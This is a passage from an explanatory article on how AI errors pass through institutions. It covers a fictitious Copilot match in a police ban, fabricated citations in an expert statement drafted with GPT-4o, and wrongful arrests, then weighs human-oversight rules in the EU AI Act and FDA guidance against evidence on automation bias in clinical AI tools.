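Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's work and blamed confirmation bias, saying the force had looked for evidence to support a ban. A fictitious match that supported a ban was unlikely to get much scrutiny. Cooke also found several other inaccuracies, so the group might well have imposed the ban without Copilot's mistake. The case is therefore weaker evidence of the harm this mistake caused than of how an AI error passes through an institution.

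In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert statement by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, because it cited articles that did not exist. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting the statement and, despite his knowledge of the subject, had not caught the false references. Searching for the titles would have exposed them.

In all three cases, somebody outside the original process had a reason to look for the error. Williams knew he had not stolen the watches, politicians and journalists were questioning the ban, and opposing lawyers had reason to check Hancock's statement. Errors that nobody challenges rarely become case reports. The known wrongful arrests therefore can't provide an error rate, even if the list is accurate. Calculating one would require knowing how many searches led to an arrest and having a reliable way to find out which of the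 people arrested were innocent.

### What the rules ask of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some used in policing and medicine. Developers must design each system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

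For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this rule as disproportionate. The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as policing, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

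Awareness alone seems unlikely to help much. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled physicians even after 20 hours of AI training. Letting people disregard advice also doesn't ensure that they do so wisely. Penda's clinicians were free to disregard advice, but most of the advice they disregarded was advice that the experts considered sound.

The requirement for two people is more promising, but its value depends on what "separately" means in practice. The state examiner and the contractor had both looked at Williams's photograph before his arrest, though the contractor would probably not have met the Act's standard of competence. Even two trained examiners could repeat the same mistake if the second knew the first one's conclusion, or if both compared the same poor image with a face that software had selected for its similarity. The Dutch fingerprint procedure deals with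 the first problem by having examiners analyse the mark independently, but only evidence from another source can deal with the second.

American law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as the programs used in colonoscopy.

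The FDA's current guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language description of how the software reaches its recommendations, the data behind it and the results of its validation. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unusual patient information. The revised guidance is more permissive about tools that offer a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

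This information would help a clinician who has time to use it. PreA's reports gave evidence for and against each diagnosis, but the specialists spent only 15 seconds on each report. To judge whether a particular red alert was right, a Penda clinician needed to know which vital sign or drug dose had triggered it, which a general description of a model's training data would not have shown.

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so Penda and the researchers did the monitoring. Penda tracked how many red alerts each clinician left unresolved and used those figures to decide whom to coach. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's test for exemption requires a hospital to keep such a record. Penda's figure counts only unresolved alerts, so experts would also have to review a sample of cases to determine whether clinicians were rejecting bad advice or ignoring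 good advice.
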